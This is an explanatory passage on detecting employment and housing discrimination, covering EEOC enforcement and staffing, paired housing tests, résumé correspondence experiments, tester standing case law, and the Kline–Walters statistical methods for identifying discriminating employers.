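For years the reports left out credit history, which made racial gaps in denials hard to interpret. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information for *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996). Boston lenders had denied 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. After adjusting for credit history, debts and other factors, the researchers still found a gap of about eight percentage points.

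Since 2018 many lenders have also had to report credit scores, debt ratios and the recommendations of automated underwriting software. Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used these confidential data in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022) and could explain all but one to two percentage points of the racial gap in denials. Some of the remainder probably reflected risks they couldn't observe. The public version of the data omits credit scores, so an outside group that finds a large gap at one bank can't make the same adjustment. A regulator can make it and then inspect the bank's loan files. Neither can use the data to count people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying.

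### Staff, money and the backlog

The EEOC employed about 3,400 people in 1980 and just over 2,000 by 2015. It has lost roughly another 10% of its staff since January 2025, according to Employment Law Worldview. Its budget rose from $367 million in 2010 to $455 million in 2025, but fell by about a sixth after adjusting for inflation. It requested $435 million for fiscal 2026, according to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*.

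The agency's number of field attorneys has fallen faster, from 210 in 2023 to 159 in 2025. A table in the general counsel's report shows that litigation funding dropped from $3.48 million to $2.01 million in fiscal 2025, although the report's text states that it rose.

The EEOC filed 94 lawsuits in fiscal 2025. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) counted 93 and called that a ten-year low, but the agency's own figures show lower totals in 2016, 2020 and 2022. The agency filed as many as 300 in some earlier years, and Littler (2026) counted about 97 in fiscal 2026. Of the 94 suits in fiscal 2025, 59 sought relief for one person and only six were systemic. The commission had approved all six before it lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed two Democratic members. It regained a quorum that October.

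With so few people, an agency that starts its own investigations has less time for workers who have complained. Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican, made this objection at a 2015 hearing, published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Oversight of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2016). He said the EEOC was looking for cases without complaints, including one against Texas Roadhouse, while 75,658 people waited for it to resolve their complaints. Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, blamed the backlog on budget cuts, which she said had left the agency with over 700 fewer full-time employees than in 1995. Jenny Yang, then the EEOC's chair, said the agency was hiring and training more frontline staff.

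Alexander was right that there is a trade-off, but investigations that the EEOC starts itself can't explain most of the backlog. The agency opened 239 of them in fiscal 2015, when it received about 89,000 charges. Even if each took as much work as 50 ordinary charges, together they would have taken as much work as about 12,000 charges, well short of the backlog. A systemic case can also help many people who would never have filed. More than 2,000 people received money from the 13 systemic lawsuits that the agency resolved in fiscal 2025.

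Alexander also complained about the quality of the EEOC's cases, and the evidence for this complaint was stronger. In a case over an education company's credit checks, the agency had no record of applicants' race, so its expert had people guess it from driver's-license photographs. A federal appeals court called this a "homemade methodology" and ruled against the EEOC in 2014.

### Who chooses the targets

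When an agency opens a case without a complaint, its leaders, rather than workers, decide what it investigates. In its plan for 2024 to 2028, the EEOC promised to use commissioner's charges and directed investigations against pay discrimination instead of depending on complaints. On June 4, 2026, the commission replaced that plan with its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), which favors cases of intentional discrimination and confirms the end of the agency's disparate-impact lawsuits.

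The new plan singles out diversity programs. Its examples of potentially unlawful practices include hiring targets that work as quotas, rules requiring every shortlist to be diverse, and bonuses tied to workforce makeup. It also makes employers that prefer foreign visa holders to American workers an enforcement priority.

The commission's two main reasons are that it considers intentional discrimination inherently worse than an unintended disparity and that it has too few staff to pursue everything. It also describes itself as an executive agency that should advance the president's policies. Chair Andrea Lucas presents the change as a return to "evenhanded enforcement", since Title VII protects white workers and men too.

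Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, dissented, calling the plan a "dramatic shift" that would harm the workers the agency exists to protect. A group of former senior EEOC and Labor Department officials also condemned it (Hoff, 2026, *Ex-Officials Call EEOC's New Enforcement Plan Simplistic*).

A program that reserves jobs for one race is disparate treatment, and the EEOC has good reason to pursue it. But such programs are often easy to find, because companies announce them and employees hear about them. A recruiter who skips applications with Black names is harder to detect, because the recruiter doesn't announce it. An agency that can open only a few dozen investigations a year would find more hidden discrimination by opening them where complaints are least likely.

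One commissioner can still open an investigation that the majority would not choose. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Commissioner Charge Hike Puts More Power in Members’ Hands* (2024) describes commissioners doing so while their party was in the minority. Lucas filed a charge against the University of Pennsylvania over alleged antisemitism in December 2023, when Democrats controlled the commission. A court ordered the university to comply with the resulting subpoena in March 2026, but the order is on hold during an appeal. Kotagal could do the same today, but turning a charge into a lawsuit would be harder because nearly every suit has needed a commission vote since January 2026.

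Another of Lucas's charges, on behalf of Jewish employees, preceded a $21 million settlement with Columbia University in July 2025. The university did not admit wrongdoing. EEOC (2026) calls the settlement the agency's largest public one in nearly 20 years. But the payment was part of a wider deal to restore most of the about $400 million in research grants to Columbia that the government had canceled, so the amount shows little about what a commissioner's charge can achieve by itself.

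The 2026 plan still lists patterns of intentional discrimination in hiring among its priorities, so it covers an employer that consistently passes over Black applicants. But race featured in only two of the 94 lawsuits the agency filed in fiscal 2025, compared with 13.5% of those it filed in fiscal 2024, and neither of the two concerned hiring.

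## Testing with matched applicants

Federal agencies seldom look for recruiters who skip applications with Black names, but an outsider can test for this by sending a recruiter matched applications and comparing the replies. Housing groups have used this method for decades, sending testers who ask about an apartment only to find out how the landlord treats them. Most groups use paired tests, in which two matched applicants differ only in a protected characteristic.

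### A housing test from start to finish

Suppose a fair-housing group hears that an apartment complex turns Black renters away. A coordinator picks two testers of the same sex and about the same age, one Black and one white, and gives each an invented job, income, household and moving date. Groups often make the Black tester's income slightly higher, so the landlord can't blame finances for turning that tester away.

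The testers then practice behaving like ordinary renters. They learn to write down what the agent said and did, not how the visit felt. Many coordinators don't tell testers who their partner is or which characteristic the test concerns, because testers who expect hostility may see it where there is none.

The two testers visit separately, perhaps an hour apart, and follow the same script. Each asks what is available on a given date, what the rent, deposit and fees are, and whether they can see a unit. Someone could rent the last apartment between the visits, so a careful coordinator may send a second white tester after the Black tester. The testers write their reports the same day without talking to each other, and some carry a recorder where the law allows it. The coordinator then compares the reports and, if they differ, usually repeats the test.

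In the spring of 1995, a rental agent near Miami told a young Black tester with a tape recorder that Kendall House Apartments had nothing available. Agents there offered apartments to white testers, according to AJJCS's *Understanding the Federal Fair Housing Testing Program* (2023). The tests showed this difference in treatment, but not that agents used a code to mark Black people's rental applications. Former employees revealed the code only after the Justice Department sued, saying the owner had told agents to color in the letters "O" and "P" on those applications. The case settled for $1 million.

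Differences in treatment are often subtler than a false claim that there are no vacancies. *Assessing Strategies to Combat Housing Discrimination in New York City* (Fang, Guess and Humphreys 2014) reports an experiment for the city's human rights commission in which a Black, a Hispanic and a white tester visited the same apartment listings. Agents later offered an apartment to 11.8% of the white testers and 6.1% of the Hispanic testers. Black testers also did worse than white testers, but that gap was smaller and could be due to chance. Before some visits, the city had phoned the landlord or broker to describe the penalties for discrimination. Those calls cut the gap in offers between white and Hispanic testers by an estimated 7.8 percentage points. That is more than the original gap, so the estimate is probably too high, but it suggests that some landlords discriminate less when they think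 they might get caught.

### Written applications

A correspondence experiment replaces the testers with fictitious written applications. Researchers randomly assign a characteristic to each one, usually through the applicant's name, and count the replies.

However carefully a coordinator matches two people, one may be more charming or better dressed. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending résumés instead and randomly assigning each one a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. A good school, a long commute or a typo is then equally likely to appear under either kind of name. Across many applications these differences tend to cancel out, so any gap in replies too large to be due to chance must come from the names.

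The best-known example is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. From Massachusetts birth records, they chose names far more common among one race than the other, and they asked members of the public which race each name suggested. Most ads received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, with one white and one Black name in each pair. Each fictitious applicant had a phone number with voicemail, so the researchers could record who got a call.

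| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés sent | 2,435 | 2,435 |
| Share that got a callback | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Résumés sent per callback | about 10 | about 15 |

The contact gap, the difference between the two groups' reply rates, was 3.2 percentage points, or about 4.1 standard deviations by the formula for comparing two selection rates. That is far too large to attribute to chance. A white name increased callbacks by as much as about eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé also helped white applicants considerably more than Black applicants, so Black applicants couldn't easily overcome the gap by acquiring better credentials.

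About two decades later, Kline and colleagues' experiment found a smaller gap, 2.1 percentage points, even though large employers replied much more often. In relative terms, white names got about 50% more callbacks in the older study and about 9% more in the newer one. This doesn't show that discrimination has fallen, because large companies may always have discriminated less than the employers who advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Hamilton and Dixon's *Shifting the Burden of Proof* describes a review of 28 hiring experiments since 1989 that found no change over time in racial discrimination.

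### Do the gaps measure race?

Names can signal class as well as race. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt (2004) found that mothers in California who gave their children distinctively Black names tended to be poorer and less educated. An employer who ignores Lakisha might therefore be reacting to the class her name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether names more common among less educated mothers got fewer callbacks than other names of the same race, and found little sign of it.

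Rajeev Darolia and colleagues (2016) instead used surnames held mostly by Black Americans, such as Washington and Jefferson, with ordinary first names. They sent about 9,000 résumés and found no racial gap. But S. Michael Gaddis (2017) showed that many people don't read such names as Black. Researchers face a trade-off, because the names that signal race most clearly often signal class too.

Class signals in names can't explain gaps found by in-person tests, because employers can see the tester's race and coordinators can match how testers dress and speak. In New York City, Devah Pager and Bruce Western sent matched young men to apply for the same jobs. According to Hamilton and Dixon, 31% of white testers got a callback or an offer, compared with 25% of Latino and 15% of Black testers.

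James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that testers who know a study's purpose might unconsciously behave in ways that produce the expected result. Strict scripts and recordings reduce this risk, and written applications remove it. The New York housing study is also somewhat reassuring, because white testers reported more trouble over their qualifications on the phone than Black or Hispanic testers did, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues expected. Pager and Western's testers could rarely tell when an employer had discriminated against them, which would have made it hard to exaggerate the discrimination deliberately.

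Heckman and Siegelman also raised a problem that affects written applications. The measured racial gap depends partly on how good the researchers make the résumés. Suppose an employer wants only exceptional people and believes that white and Black applicants are equally good on average but that white applicants vary more. If the résumés are mediocre, the employer will contact more of the white applicants, since more of them might turn out to be exceptional. With excellent résumés, the same belief could favor Black applicants. David Neumark (2012) devised a correction, applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, and still found evidence of discrimination. The problem matters less in law than in economics, because acting on a belief about a racial group is still disparate treatment.

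Another objection is that callbacks don't measure hiring, since an employer could call back fewer Black applicants but treat those it interviews generously. Lincoln Quillian, John Lee and Mariana Oliver (2020) checked this with 12 experiments, mostly using live testers, that continued to the job offer. White or other majority applicants got 53% more callbacks than minority applicants but 145% more offers, so the callback gap understated the total discrimination in those studies. But the size of the callback gap only weakly predicted how much more discrimination followed, so callback data alone don't show how an employer treats the people it interviews.

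Employers also object to spending time on people who don't want the job. Kline and colleagues sent each company an average of about 770 applications. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 26 hours, spread over many locations. That is little time for a large company, but ten applications to a small shop could take up an owner's evening, and a fictitious candidate might delay a call to a real one. Researchers limit the harm by promptly turning down any interview. They can't ask permission first, because an employer who knows about a test may behave differently.

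AJJCS rejects landlords' frequent claim that testing is entrapment, arguing that a test cannot trap a law-abiding landlord into discriminating. A tester who asks an ordinary question about an apartment gives the landlord no incentive to lie.

### Testing as enforcement in housing

The Justice Department sent out its first housing testers in 1992. By February 2025, it had resolved 111 pattern-or-practice cases with evidence from its tests and recovered more than $15.3 million, according to the department's *Fair Housing Testing Program*. That is between three and four cases a year, with an average recovery of about $138,000. Most of the cases involved agents who lied about vacancies or offered different terms because of race, national origin or familial status.

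The testers include trained volunteers from the department's non-legal staff and people from local groups. In Lowell, Massachusetts, for example, a Cambodian American civic organization helped recruit them. Agents at Pine Properties told the Cambodian American testers to complete an application and wait for credit or job checks before they could see an apartment, but showed white testers around without these requirements. The company agreed to pay $158,000.

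The department also uses testing to check whether defendants keep their promises. It sued a New York couple over decades of sexual harassment of tenants, and they agreed to let an independent manager run their properties. Testing helped show that they were still involved, and a court held them in contempt.

It is unclear how much testing the department still does. The Civil Rights Division had about 400 attorneys before 2025 and 110 by June 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Remedies Abandoned*. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Supplemental Memo on Shifting Enforcement Priorities and Staffing Changes* (2025) reproduces new instructions to the section that runs the testing program. They gave priority to servicemembers' rights, religious land use and "racially discriminatory lending programs", and did not mention the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Justice's *Fiscal Year 2027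 Performance Budget Narrative* requests an increase in the division's positions from 353 to 639, slightly above its 2025 level, but its passage on housing does not mention testing.

Private groups do most housing testing, and many depend on HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program, which Congress began as a pilot in 1987. About two-thirds of the program's money normally pays for investigations, including tests. Groups can use the results to sue or pass them to the government. The Justice Department sued several owners of apartments in Pearl, Mississippi, based on tests by the Louisiana Fair Housing Action Center (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Files Race Discrimination Lawsuit Against Pearl, Mississippi Property Owners*).

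A 2011 HUD study found that complaints backed by these groups were much more likely than others to end in a settlement or a finding of discrimination, and it described testing evidence as particularly valuable. But the groups also drop weak complaints before sending them on, so the difference doesn't show how much the tests contributed.

Since 2025, HUD has repeatedly tried to cut or redirect this money:

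- **February 2025.** HUD canceled 78 grants, worth about $30 million in all according to WHCP (2025). A judge temporarily ordered it to restore them in March.
- **Summer 2025.** Fair-housing groups sued HUD for withholding more than $20 million in further grants. A judge ruled against HUD in July.
- **July 2026.** HUD announced new rules for the $56 million that Congress had provided for fiscal 2025. They set aside nothing for the usual investigation grants and $25 million for a single law school, according to the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

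HUD said the new rules would modernize and strengthen the program. On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in Boston rejected that explanation as a pretext and ordered HUD to distribute the money as it had the year before. The order does not cover the rules for fiscal 2026, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026). Those rules bar any group that received a grant from the 2023 or 2024 budget (Office of Congressman Al Green, 2026). The groups have asked the court to strike them down too.

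Congress provided another $56 million for fiscal 2026. But HUD's *Fair Housing Activities* shows that for fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $26 million for state and local agencies and nothing for private groups.

### Why employment testing stayed rare

Employment has never had a comparable grant program. Tests with live applicants are also harder to run for jobs than for apartments. Testers need believable work histories and may have to attend interviews. Most applicants are unsuccessful whatever their race, so the result from one pair is little evidence of whether an employer discriminates.

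In 1990 the Urban Institute, a research organization, sent matched pairs of young men, one white and one Black, to apply for entry-level jobs in Washington and Chicago. The white tester advanced further in the hiring process in 20% of tests, and the Black tester did in 7%.

The EEOC tried testing in 1997, hiring two nonprofits, the Fair Employment Council of Greater Washington and the Legal Assistance Foundation of Chicago, reportedly for $200,000 in total. Hamilton and Dixon, who interviewed officials from the time, conclude that the agency gave the project too little time and money to produce useful results. At a budget hearing, a House subcommittee chairman attacked the project and Speaker Newt Gingrich questioned it, saying he wanted more resources to go to people who had complained. The Labor Department ran its own trial with federal contractors at about the same time. In 2007 the EEOC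 promised to explore testing again, but Hamilton and Dixon know of no serious attempt.

Legal scholars have disagreed about whether the EEOC may run tests. Michael Yelnosky pointed out that Title VII gives the agency access to evidence related to a charge under investigation, which suggests that it can't start by testing employers nobody has accused. Leroy Clark replied that the statute lets the agency work with private organizations and individuals, and doesn't exclude testers. Yelnosky's objection is weaker for age discrimination. For race and sex discrimination, the agency could avoid the objection if a commissioner filed a charge based on a private group's tests.

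### Whether a tester can sue

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A tester who never wanted the apartment they asked about might not seem to have such an injury.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument for housing in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, asked about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. The company told her it had none but told a white tester about vacancies. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person" because of race that a home is unavailable when it isn't. The Court held that the act gave Coleman a right to truthful information, so the lie injured her even if she had expected it and didn't intend to rent. Her white partner could not sue on that ground because the company had told the partner the truth. The nonprofit that employed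 Coleman could sue if the company's conduct had impaired its counseling and referral services.

Title VII doesn't include an equivalent right to truthful information about jobs. Lower courts have disagreed about whether testers can sue under it, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. In *Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected claims by Black testers whom an employment agency had turned away. The court applied the law as it stood before Congress allowed damages under Title VII in 1991, so the ruling doesn't necessarily bar claims by later testers. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the appeals court in Chicago let two Black testers who had applied for receptionist jobs sue under Title VII. But it held that they couldn't sue under Section 1981, which has no cap on damages, because they never meant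 to accept a job.

The Supreme Court's more recent rulings on standing have made testers' position less secure. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Court held that only people whose reports the bureau had sent to outside businesses could seek damages over the false flags, because breaking a statute is not by itself a concrete injury. Landlords can now argue that lying to a tester causes no concrete injury either. Testers can answer that the Court has long treated discrimination as an injury in itself, even when the victim loses no money.

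In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether a tester had standing to sue. Deborah Laufer, a disabled woman, had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites lacked accessibility information, though she did not plan to stay at them. She dropped her claims before the Court ruled, and it dismissed the case without deciding the question.

Organizations have faced a separate problem with standing since the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about the abortion drug mifepristone. Medical groups opposed to abortion said they had spent money studying the drug's risks and campaigning against its approval. The Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" and called *Havens* an unusual case that it had been careful not to extend. Some courts now read *Havens* narrowly. 600 Camp's *Organizational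 Injury Standing* describes an appeals ruling that two legal-services nonprofits couldn't challenge a Texas immigration law on the basis of what they had spent responding to it.

The 2024 decision didn't overrule *Havens*, so a fair-housing group that counsels renters can still argue that a landlord's lies interfere with that work. But the cost of running a test is a weak basis for a lawsuit. An individual renter or tester is in a stronger position than an organization. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee refused to apply the new limits to an individual who said a housing provider's conduct had deterred him. Government agencies can enforce the law without showing an injury, and many state courts have looser standing rules.

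Correspondence experiments have a different problem, because their applicants are invented and can't sue. Someone who uses fictitious résumés and finds that an employer contacts one group less often than another needs a real rejected applicant or an agency to bring the case.

### Whether fictitious profiles are legal

Most job sites forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. Researchers used to worry that breaking those terms was a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that bans entering a computer system without authorization or exceeding authorized access.

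Several academics who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles sued the government before running their tests. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that violating a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers didn't risk prosecution under it. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, but the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to search for police work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see.

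The Court left open whether a written policy, as opposed to a technical barrier such as a password, can put part of a system off limits. An auditor who opens a free account under an invented name probably commits no federal computer crime. An auditor who gets around a block after the site's operator has told them to stop faces a higher risk.

A website can still close the account or sue for breach of contract. In 2022, a court ruled that the data company hiQ Labs had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because hiQ's contractors used fake profiles. Auditors should never use a real person's name or Social Security number, which could be identity theft. Mortgage testers normally stop before the formal application, because lying to a bank to influence a lending decision is a federal crime.

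### How much a test proves

A paired housing test can be strong evidence by itself. If an agent tells a Black tester that nothing is available and an hour later offers a white tester an apartment, the false statement may itself be the violation. An honest agent has little reason to give different answers, so an innocent explanation becomes unlikely if this happens even a few times.

Job tests are harder to interpret, because employers ignore most applicants. Suppose an employer takes no notice of race and replies to a random quarter of applications. In a paired test, the chance that it replies to the white applicant and not the Black one is

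0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 19%.

An employer that ignores race but replies to few applicants will sometimes reply only to the white applicant, and equally often only to the Black applicant. One unequal result is therefore almost no evidence of discrimination by that employer, whereas the same result from a landlord with a vacancy would be suspicious. Bertrand and Mullainathan had this problem in their résumé study. About 88% of the employers treated the two races equally, mostly by calling nobody, while 8% favored the white names and 3% the Black names. The overall pattern was clear, but they sent only four résumés per ad, and identifying which employers discriminated takes many more applications to each one.

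Tests can also support a case that rests on other evidence. A real applicant who says the employer's reason for rejecting her is a pretext can use test results to show that the employer treats similar people differently by race. The results are weaker evidence of why it rejected her. The employer will also argue that the tests involved a different recruiter, branch or month.

### What matched applicants can't reveal

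Testing works best where strangers apply and the decision comes quickly. Testers never take the job, so they can't find out whether the company pays women less, promotes them more slowly or fires them sooner, or how a manager behaves towards staff after hours. Most of the EEOC's lawsuits in fiscal 2025 were about people losing their jobs, which testing would have missed.

Testing with invented applicants also largely excludes senior jobs. Companies often fill these through recruiters and personal contacts, and a call to a supposed former colleague would expose an invented finance director. Jobs that require a license are largely excluded too if the employer can look the license up. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study left out all jobs that employers filled by word of mouth, which applicants without the right contacts may never hear about.

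Matching also hides most disparate impact. In the earlier example of the warehouse lifting test, a man and a woman matched on strength will both pass or both fail, so a paired test will show no difference. To learn that the lifting test excludes far more women than men, an investigator needs to know how real applicants perform.

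## Identifying which employers discriminate

Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study showed that employers in Boston and Chicago favored white-sounding names on average. That average could come from nearly every employer discriminating slightly, or from a few discriminating heavily while the rest ignored race. Economists can establish that there is discrimination in a labor market without knowing which is true, but an agency that opens only a few dozen investigations a year needs to know, because it has to decide which employers to investigate.

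The difference also matters to applicants. If only a few companies discriminate, applicants who knew which ones could apply elsewhere.

### Each job as a small experiment

*Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) uses correspondence experiments to judge whether individual employers discriminate. Its model gives each job two contact probabilities, *p_w* for applications under white names and *p_b* for those under Black names. An employer discriminates in filling a job if the two probabilities differ.

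Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, only how many applications of each kind get a reply. If the employer judges each application separately, the number of replies follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in several tosses of a weighted coin. The probability that a job contacts *c* out of *L* applications from one group is

C(*L*, *c*) × *p*ᶜ × (1 − *p*)ᴸ⁻ᶜ

Here *p* is the group's contact probability and C(*L*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* applications from *L*.

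Suppose an employer receives two white and two Black applications for a job, and contacts each white applicant with probability *p_w* = 50% and each Black applicant with probability *p_b* = 25%. The chance that it contacts both white applicants and neither Black applicant is 0.5² × 0.75², or about 14%. If both probabilities were 37.5%, the chance would be about 5.5%. This result is therefore more likely with discrimination, but it can also occur without it.

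The model assumes that an employer's reply to one application doesn't depend on the others, which would be wrong if employers called the first good applicant and ignored the rest. Kline and Walters checked this with data from John Nunley and colleagues, who had sent four applications to each of 2,305 openings for recent college graduates. The number of Black names per opening varied at random from none to four. An application's chance of a reply didn't depend noticeably on the names on the other three. But many of these employers may have been hiring several people, so the assumption could still be wrong when an employer is filling a single vacancy.

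Four applications are too few to show much about discrimination at one job, but combining results from a thousand jobs shows how much it varies. If every job had the same small gap, chance would produce a predictable number of lopsided results. A larger number means that employers discriminate much more at some jobs than at others. Kline and Walters reanalyzed three experiments and found large differences between jobs in all of them. The standard deviation of the gap across jobs was roughly twice the average gap.

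One of the three, by Eva Arceo-Gomez and Raymundo Campos-Vazquez, sent eight applications to each of 802 openings in Mexico City. Women's contact rate was 3.4 percentage points higher than men's. That average doesn't reveal any discrimination against women, but Kline and Walters estimated that at least 10% of the jobs discriminated against women, while at least 20% discriminated against men.

### From a suspicious result to a probability

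Suppose an employer receives two white and two Black applications for a job and contacts only the two white applicants. If the employer ignored race and contacted two of the four, each of the six possible pairs would be equally likely, so the probability of this result would be 1/6.

The probability that the employer is innocent is different, because it also depends on how many employers discriminate. Kline and Walters estimated from Bertrand and Mullainathan's data that at most 56% of jobs that contacted exactly two of the four applicants did not discriminate. Of those jobs, 34% contacted only the two white applicants.

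Imagine 100 such jobs. At most 56 are innocent, and a sixth of those, about nine, would contact only the white applicants by chance. Since 34 of the 100 jobs did so, the probability that one of them is innocent is at most

(1/6) × 0.56 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 27%.

So nearly three-quarters of the jobs with this result discriminated, or more.

The 56% limit comes from how rarely employers produced results that innocent employers should sometimes produce by chance. An employer that ignores race and contacts two of four applicants should choose the two Black applicants one time in six. If only 10% of the jobs that contacted two applicants did that, at most 60% could be innocent, because a larger innocent share would have produced that result more often. Kline and Walters lowered the limit further by also requiring it to fit the results for jobs that contacted one, three or four applicants.

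Even when a job contacted one white applicant and nobody else, the probability that it discriminated was at least 58%. Most of that probability comes from the high base rate, since by the same estimates roughly half of the jobs that made a single contact discriminated. The fact that the applicant was white adds little, as one would expect from a single unequal test.

An employer could fairly object that this method uses other employers' behavior as evidence, which Kline and Walters call "indirect evidence". Doctors do something similar when they interpret a positive test differently for a common disease than for a rare one. Using indirect evidence to decide whom to investigate seems reasonable, but a court might be reluctant to treat frequent discrimination by similar employers as grounds for holding an employer liable.

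The answer also depends on the statistical model. In the Nunley data, Kline and Walters estimated that employers discriminated against Black applicants in at least 85% of the jobs where they contacted only the two white applicants. A simpler model of the same data, which assumes that discrimination is equally heavy in some jobs and absent from the rest, put the figure at 62%. Because 62% is below the estimated minimum of 85%, at least one of these estimates is wrong. Sampling error may explain the conflict, but neither number is precise enough to use as the probability that a particular employer broke the law.

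### Ten applications per job

Kline and Walters used the simpler model to predict what an auditor could achieve by sending more applications. In that model, employers discriminate when filling 17% of jobs, and for those jobs the odds of a reply to a Black name are about a fiftieth of the odds for a white name. The auditor accuses an employer only if the probability that it discriminates when filling the job is at least 80%. This threshold suits someone who considers a false accusation four times as bad as missing an employer that discriminates.

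With two white and two Black applications per job, the auditor would accuse almost nobody. With ten applications, the auditor would detect 7% to 10% of discriminating jobs and falsely accuse fewer than 0.2% of the others. In a market of 10,000 jobs, the numbers would be roughly as follows:

| | Jobs | Accused |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminate | 1,700 | 120 to 170 |
| Don't discriminate | 8,300 | fewer than 17 |

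Nearly nine in ten accusations would be correct, but at least nine in ten discriminating jobs would go undetected. Kline and Walters didn't test this on real employers. The result also depends on the discrimination being severe. If a job's contact rates were 25% for white applicants and 23% for Black applicants, ten applications would provide almost no evidence of the difference.

To reach 10% detection, the auditor would give the five Black applicants strong résumés and the five white applicants weak ones. An employer that prefers the weaker white applicants is very likely discriminating. But the auditor would first need another experiment to learn how much employers care about résumé quality, because this design can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of race.

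An auditor who distrusts the model might investigate more employers than one who trusts it, because the same data are consistent with slight discrimination in many jobs. To limit the damage in the worst case, the auditor would investigate jobs with only an 18% probability of discrimination under the model. That may be a reasonable standard for opening an inquiry, but it would be a poor one for publicly naming an employer.

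### Why a p-value cutoff accuses more innocent employers

A p-value is the probability that an employer who ignored race would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. An auditor who accuses every employer with a p-value below 0.01 will accuse about 1% of the innocent ones. This threshold limits each innocent employer's risk of being accused, but not the share of accused employers who are innocent.

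In the market of 10,000 jobs, a 1% cutoff could produce 83 false accusations. That might be tolerable if the test also caught 1,000 discriminating jobs, but Kline and Walters found that with four applications per job, it would catch so few that most accusations would be false. The share of false accusations rises as discrimination becomes rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 jobs discriminated, even a test that caught all of them would also flag 99 of the other 9,900, so about half of its accusations would be wrong.

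An auditor can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accused employers who are innocent. Accusing only employers that are at least 80% likely to be discriminating keeps this rate at or below 20%, provided the estimated probabilities are accurate.

### The experiment on 108 companies

Kline and Walters studied individual job openings, which close once someone is hired. For enforcement, it is more useful to know whether a company discriminates across many jobs, and Kline and colleagues designed their experiment on large employers to test this.

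The researchers began with the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. They kept 108 that regularly advertised entry-level jobs across the country, on websites where it was easy to apply. These companies employed about 15 million people. The researchers aimed to apply for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that one biased manager couldn't account for the whole company's result.

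Each job received up to eight applications, in pairs with one white and one Black name. The researchers sent the pairs a day or two apart to avoid suspicion. Applicants' age, sex, education and work history also varied at random. The researchers submitted most of the first round by hand, then switched largely to software they had written. They counted any call, email or text message within 30 days as a response. The experiment ran from October 2019 to April 2021, with a pause at the start of the pandemic.

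The gap varied widely across companies. Kline and colleagues estimated that its standard deviation, excluding variation due to chance, was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap of 2.1 points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the least discriminatory fifth accounted for under 5%.

Companies with large gaps in one round or state also tended to have them in others. Predictions based on the first three rounds had a correlation of 0.7 with the companies' underlying gaps in the last two. A job's state mattered little once the researchers accounted for the company. This is good evidence of systematic discrimination, since one careless recruiter or a bad month would not produce a gap that persists across rounds and states.

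The particular names chosen don't seem to explain the results. Contact rates did not differ significantly among first names associated with the same race and sex, even though some of those names suggest a higher social class than others.

### How the researchers identified 23 companies

Even with hundreds of applications per company, chance could greatly distort the gap measured at a single company. The standard error, the typical size of that distortion, was between 1.4 and 2.5 percentage points for the companies the researchers eventually singled out. A company with the average gap of 2.1 points could therefore easily look like one that ignored race.

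Kline and colleagues therefore used q-values, which the statistician John Storey introduced in 2002 to control the false discovery rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Find each company's p-value.** This is the probability that a company that ignored race would show at least as large a gap in favor of white applicants.
2. **Estimate how many companies ignore race.** Their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while discriminating companies' p-values should be mostly near 0. High p-values therefore come mainly from companies that ignore race. About 19 companies had p-values above 0.55, a range that covers 45% of the scale. That suggests about 19 ÷ 0.45, or 42, innocent companies in total. The true number is probably lower, because some of the 19 may discriminate.
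3. **Choose a cutoff and estimate the false accusations.** With a cutoff of 0.0257, about 42 × 0.0257, or 1.1, innocent companies would be accused by chance.
4. **Divide by the number of accused companies.** The researchers found 23 companies at or below that cutoff, so the false discovery rate is about 1.1 ÷ 23, or 4.7%.

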